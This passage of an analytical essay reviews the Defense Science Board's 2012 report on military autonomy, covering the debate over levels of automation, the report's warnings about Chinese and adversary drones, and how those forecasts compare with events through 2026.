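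Some researchers defend a more flexible version. Endsley, in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, assigns levels to individual tasks and lets them shift during operation, which avoids giving a whole vehicle one label. The task force's own source on the out-of-the-loop problem came from this school. It was a 1997 paper by David Kaber and Endsley whose title describes "intermediate levels of automation" as a way to improve safety.

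Kaber later questioned the levels-of-automation approach, and a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* debated his doubts in 2018. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, his opening paper noted criticisms such as that the levels don't identify who is responsible for the outcome. He wanted more detailed descriptions of how people respond at each level. Wickens (2017) answered in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that refining the model could meet some of these concerns.

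*Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019) summarizes the debate over levels of automation. Endsley still found levels useful as part of a model that also covered displays and monitoring. Cummings thought they were useful only for classifying systems. Naikar objected that they describe who does a task, when designers also need to know who else could do it if circumstances change. In a separate reply to Kaber, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning questioned whether the existing experiments could guide the design of complex workplaces.

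Kaber advised using levels early in a project to identify workable ways of dividing functions between people and machines, and then turning to other methods. This is a reasonable compromise because it keeps levels as a tool for comparing designs while addressing the task force's main complaint, that a higher level was treated as the goal.

### The task force's alternative

The Defense Science Board proposed replacing levels of autonomy with a framework for examining each design from three angles. Designers would ask how autonomy affects people at different ranks, from the vehicle's operator to the mission commander, and how the division of work should change over the course of a mission. They would also weigh five trade-offs: optimal performance against resilience, efficiency against thoroughness in planning, centralized against distributed action, local against global views of the battlefield,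 and short-term against long-term goals. For example, a sensor that improves the local view can overload analysts with data.

The framework is a useful list of questions, but it offers no method for scoring the answers, so two program managers could apply it to the same drone and reach opposite conclusions. The task force presented it as a "candidate" for the department to refine and did not report a trial on a new procurement. The framework also drew on the members' own research. One of its trade-offs was based on an article on responsible robotics by Robin Murphy, the co-chair, and David Woods. Woods also co-wrote a book cited on brittleness, and Murphy co-wrote the chapter behind the air traffic control argument. Their expertise makes the framework better informed, but a test by outsiders would have been stronger evidence that it worked.

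The department seems to have made more use of the task force's research priorities. Bornstein's 2015 briefing listed the framework's three parts on an introductory slide but grouped the Pentagon's autonomy research, worth $149 million in the 2015 budget, under four other headings: perception and reasoning, human-machine collaboration, teams of machines, and testing. These closely match the four research areas the task force had told the department to emphasize. The match does not prove influence, since the military laboratories were already working on all four.

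## China's drones and the warning about adversaries

The task force's framework and research priorities dealt with American vehicles. In the last chapter of its report, it asked what other countries and armed groups could do with the same technology. It found little evidence that the Defense Department was planning for this and warned that enemy drones and robots might become the next "knowable" capability surprise. Such a surprise occurs when an enemy uses a capability that American forces could have foreseen but did not prepare for.

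According to the Defense Science Board, more than 50 countries had bought surveillance drones, and many had started their own programs, which generally lagged behind the American effort. The task force expected the United States to account for about three-quarters of research spending on unmanned systems over the following decade, but gave no source for that forecast. It also presented a chart as showing the world market, although the chart's title refers only to the US market.

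### What the task force said about China

The task force examined only one country in detail, China. It wrote that China had expanded its research faster than any other country in recent years, and that every major manufacturer for the Chinese military had a research center for unmanned systems. China had also made drones a new focus of its arms exports, while strict rules limited American sales.

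The most specific claim was about a new reconnaissance drone, which pictures and models showed to be a jet about the size of the American Avenger. It had a joined wing, in which the tail surfaces meet the main wing, and the task force thought the design could considerably increase range and payload. Unnamed American analysts suggested that the aircraft could find targets for the anti-ship ballistic missiles China had designed, since it might cruise at 60,000 feet with a radar range of 300 miles. A Japanese patrol aircraft had also photographed a drone near a Chinese fleet off Okinawa. The drone had probably taken off from one of the ships.

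The task force thought China still lagged behind the United States technologically, and it could not determine how many of the Chinese systems were in service. Data on production was "nearly non-existent", so any assessment of what the Chinese military was acquiring was "bound to be speculative".

Most of the evidence seems to have come from the press. The picture captions credit *Aviation Week*, *Defense News*, the *People's Daily*, a website called Japan Security Watch and a *Washington Post* graphic of 4 July 2011, and the text on China has no footnotes. The task force named the failure to collect intelligence on foreign unmanned systems as one of the United States' self-imposed weaknesses.

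The task force gave no growth figures to support its claim that China's research grew faster than every other country's, and no evidence for its remark that China had "seemingly unlimited resources". Air shows are weak evidence, because manufacturers exhibit models of aircraft that they only hope to build. The task force's more modest claim, that China was working hard to catch up, was reasonable given how many designs China had put on display.

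### How the China forecasts turned out

China did put the WZ-7, a large joined-wing reconnaissance drone, into service, and it appears to be the aircraft in the 2011 pictures. *PLA Air Force unveils three-drone system with GJ-3A debut* (Liang, 2026) describes state television footage of the WZ-7 and two other drones, which supply intelligence to China's army, navy and Rocket Force, the service that operates its ballistic missiles. An aviation magazine editor told Liang that drones play a key role in finding and designating targets in operations against aircraft carriers, which is close to the use the American analysts had suggested. But Liang was writing for a Chinese state newspaper, which has reason to make such weapons look effective, and described no test in which a WZ-7 guided a missile to a ship.

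The Pentagon's assessments support the forecast that China would catch up. In its December 2024 annual report on Chinese military power, the department concluded that China's air force was rapidly closing the gap in producing and fielding drones, according to FlightGlobal. The next edition described growing efforts to put artificial intelligence into unmanned systems, according to a summary by FDD (2025), a Washington think tank. The task force also said China would "perhaps ultimately" overtake the West, but this claim is too vague to assess because the task force gave neither a date nor a measure.

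The report was mostly right about exports. Over the next decade, China sold armed drones to Iraq, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and others, including countries that could not get American ones. The claim that China had no constraints like the American ones became less accurate in 2023, when Beijing restricted exports of some drones and drone parts.

The task force also thought China could move fast because it lacked many of the political processes that slow democracies. But in 2026, writers in the Chinese military's newspaper complained that their chain of command was too slow for drone warfare, according to DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026). They pointed to Delta, the software Ukrainian forces use to share a picture of the battlefield. American analysts doubted that the Communist Party would let officers make combat decisions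 themselves.

The task force's section on China covered military manufacturers but not the civilian drone industry, which soon became the world's largest. That industry has since eased the shortage of information. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) calls data from civilian manufacturers and research institutes a "treasure trove" for anyone assessing China's military technology.

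### War with a comparable power

Murphy and Shields noted in their slides that the task force was told to consider both "symmetric" and "asymmetric" adversaries. A symmetric adversary has aims and weapons similar to those of the United States, and the task force imagined four conflicts with one.

The task force was least worried about an attack on the US mainland. An enemy would need aircraft carriers, very long-range drones or a nearby base, such as one in Cuba, and American air defenses could already deal with drones the size of a Predator. High-flying drones like the Global Hawk would be harder to stop, but the task force did not expect enemy drones to change the odds significantly in the near or middle term. This reasoning is sound for aircraft that need runways, but it does not cover small drones that agents could bring into the country and launch close to their targets.

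The task force thought an American attack on the adversary's homeland would be much more dangerous. It expected the adversary to close or damage land bases within moderate range, which would force the United States to rely on carriers. The adversary could then use air, surface and underwater drones to find those carriers, and could threaten supply convoys, which had not faced an air attack in generations. Drones flying from nearby bases would not depend on satellites, and those with enough autonomy could keep operating even if the Americans jammed their radio links.

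In a regional war like the one in Korea, an enemy could launch large numbers of small drones from its own territory while the Americans treated it as off limits. The fourth case was surveillance before fighting began. Drones that tracked ships and troop movements would need neither weapons nor stealth, so they could be cheap. The information they gathered could make an opening attack more effective.

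The United States and China have not fought, so these scenarios remain untested. The war in Ukraine offers partial evidence on the task force's argument that heavy losses would eventually favor the side with more unmanned vehicles, if crewed forces took longer to train than the machines took to build. Ukraine will build more than 5 million drones in 2026, according to *Ukraine will build 5M drones in 2026. NATO must learn how* (Novelly, 2026). No country could train pilots nearly that fast. But most of these drones are small and disposable, and Russia also builds them in large numbers, so mass production has not given either side a decisive advantage.

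### Cheap drones and weaker enemies

The task force thought drones would help weaker adversaries more than near equals, mainly because of cost. Small drones were cheap and easy to make, while American forces had few dedicated defenses against them apart from fighters and surface-to-air missiles. An enemy could build them as fast as the United States destroyed them, and spend much less doing so.

The task force did not give prices for either side. The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) later gave the example of a $400 drone on the shopping site Alibaba, with an advertised payload of one kilogram and a flight time of 18 minutes. A missile costs far more, but the defender may have cheaper options, such as a gun or a jammer. The 2012 task force acknowledged that many cheaper defenses were possible and that the military had not yet fielded them.

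Unarmed enemy drones could also cause trouble. The task force thought the biggest operational problem might be crowded airspace, since American drones could not detect other unmanned vehicles. It compared a mass of simple drones flying at random to a flock of geese at the end of a runway. Drones with cameras could also take away the Americans' advantage in surveillance and expose troops to ambush.

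The Islamic State's use of drones soon provided strong evidence for the warning. During the fighting around Mosul in 2016 and 2017, its members used commercial drones to watch Iraqi troops and drop small explosives on them, while the United States and its allies controlled the airspace. The task force had predicted that small drones would be hard to counter even where the United States had air superiority. The drones did not decide the battle, however, and Iraqi forces retook the city in July 2017.

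The task force underestimated the military damage smuggled drones could do. Citing Peter Singer's book *Wired for War*, it wrote that enemies could bring cheap drones into the United States, or build them there, and fly them over military sites. It expected little military effect but thought the public alarm could rival that after the attacks of 11 September 2001. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine launched 117 smuggled drones from trucks near air bases deep inside Russia. Ukraine reported hitting 41 aircraft, and American officials estimated about 20. Even 20 would be a serious military loss, because the aircraft hit included long-range bombers that Russia cannot easily replace.

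Ukraine's intelligence service had more skill and resources than the weak adversaries the task force had in mind. But a comparable power would also have that skill and those resources, so the attack also weakens the reassuring judgment about the US mainland. An attacker who can bring drones close to the target by truck doesn't need a nearby air base.

Drones have so far caused disruption and suspicion in the United States, but no comparable attack. Vincent reported hundreds of mysterious drone incursions in recent years, some over sensitive military installations (*One year in, America's counter-drone task force*, 2026). Investigators have not publicly explained several of the more sophisticated ones. The task force had also mentioned drug cartels as possible users. In September 2026, officials warned that cartel drone operations on the Mexican border were becoming more creative every day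 (Vincent, *Cartel drone ops on the U.S.-Mexico border 'get more creative every day'*, 2026).

### Weak points of the American fleet

The task force warned that an enemy could jam the radio and satellite links that American drones depended on. An enemy might also outbid the Pentagon for commercial satellite capacity. Hackers could block a drone's controls or take them over, though the task force said it lacked the resources to study cyber security thoroughly. No American drone carried countermeasures against attack. The task force left out interference with GPS, the satellite navigation system, because the threat was already well known.

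That omission is surprising because Iran had captured an RQ-170, a stealthy American reconnaissance drone, largely intact in December 2011. Iranian officials said their forces had brought it down by electronic means, while American officials blamed a malfunction, and the public evidence does not settle the matter. The task force had finished gathering information two months before the capture, but it was still revising the report in 2012, since the report discussed a defense strategy published that January. The report mentioned the RQ-170 in connection with the raid on Osama bin Laden and called for more such aircraft in defended airspace, but it did not mention the capture in its discussion of weaknesses.

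The task force also contradicted itself about how much opposition drones had faced. It wrote in its summary that "most" experience had come in uncontested skies, but in the chapter on adversaries it wrote "all". "All" was wrong even before the RQ-170 was lost, because an Iraqi fighter had shot down a Predator in December 2002. The summary's claim was correct, and later losses have made it one of the report's most important warnings.

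Yemen's Houthi rebels shot down 17 American drones over nine years, according to The Washington Times (2026). The United States lost far more drones in the war with Iran, which began in February 2026. Officials quoted by the *Washington Post* said it lost at least 45 Reapers, about a quarter of the prewar fleet, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US lost 45 Reaper drones during Iran war, equaling 25% of stockpile*. That share is consistent with the prewar fleet of about 185 reported in ynet Global's *25% of US Reaper drone fleet lost in war with Iran* (2026).

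The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Reapers were easy targets because they fly slowly and often at low altitude. Some crashed after their communications links failed, another weakness the task force had identified, but the officials did not say how many. Sending the Reapers may still have been the right decision. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, called the Reaper "perhaps the most valuable player" of the war, and no crew is lost when one goes down. It is also unclear how many of the lost Reapers would have survived with countermeasures.

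### The recommendations and the response

The Defense Science Board wanted intelligence agencies to assess how potential adversaries might use autonomous systems, and it wanted the armed services to develop tactics against those systems. It said war games should include enemy drones without assuming that the enemy would follow American rules, and "red teams", groups that play the opponent, should look for ways to defeat American systems. The task force cautioned against "mirroring" because the best answer to an advanced enemy drone might not be a more advanced American one.

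In 2016, another Defense Science Board panel asked for much the same things: a permanent red team, more intelligence on foreign systems, and exercises in which the opposing side had autonomous machines. It warned that the Pentagon had already made the mistake of concentrating on attack in cyber and electronic warfare, and had later spent large sums protecting its own systems. The panel also used the idea of a mirror image differently, to mean that adversaries might not use autonomy as the United States did, and in particular might place fewer limits on lethal weapons.

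The repeated requests suggest that the board thought the department had not done enough. The board took up the subject again in 2020 with a separate study on countering autonomy, which Armistead (2020) introduced to defense researchers in *Defense Science Board Counter Autonomy Report Executive Summary*.

In 2025, the Pentagon set up Joint Interagency Task Force 401 to coordinate the government's defenses against drones. Its director, Brigadier General Matt Ross, said in November 2026 that it had asked the intelligence agencies for "authoritative assessments" of the threat at home and abroad, as Vincent reported in *Counter-UAS task force turns to Intelligence Community for input* (2026). The 2012 task force had recommended something similar, although the agencies may well have produced other assessments in between. Task Force 401 has also published a guide that gives the services a shared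 baseline of tactical knowledge, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Joint Interagency Task Force 401 Publishes Counter-UAS Reference Guide* (2026).

Ross warned against a tendency to "confuse a sense of vulnerability with a sense of threat". The 2012 report has this problem. It described many ways to harm American forces but had little information on who was able to use them or intended to. Exercises in 2026 suggest that the vulnerability, at least, was real. Ukrainian drone operators "easily" defeated American forces in them, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story cited in Semafor's *US develops cheaper drones in arms shift* (2026).

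The task force wrote that the Pentagon had sharply cut funding for unmanned systems after every major conflict since the Second World War, and that doing so again after Iraq and Afghanistan "could be the biggest vulnerability of them all". Instead, the Air Force flew more patrols over the next two years. In October 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was seeking $50 billion to expand production of autonomous and robotic systems, according to *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026).

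The Pentagon is also looking for cheaper replacements for drones like the Reaper. Ars Technica's *US seeks cheaper hunter-killer drones after Iran destroys $1B worth of Reapers* (2026) reports that the Pentagon, in a request to industry, called its reliance on aircraft costing more than $30 million each "unsustainable" against increasingly cheap air defenses. It wants large numbers of drones cheap enough to lose, seeking the same cost advantage that the task force had expected America's enemies to exploit.
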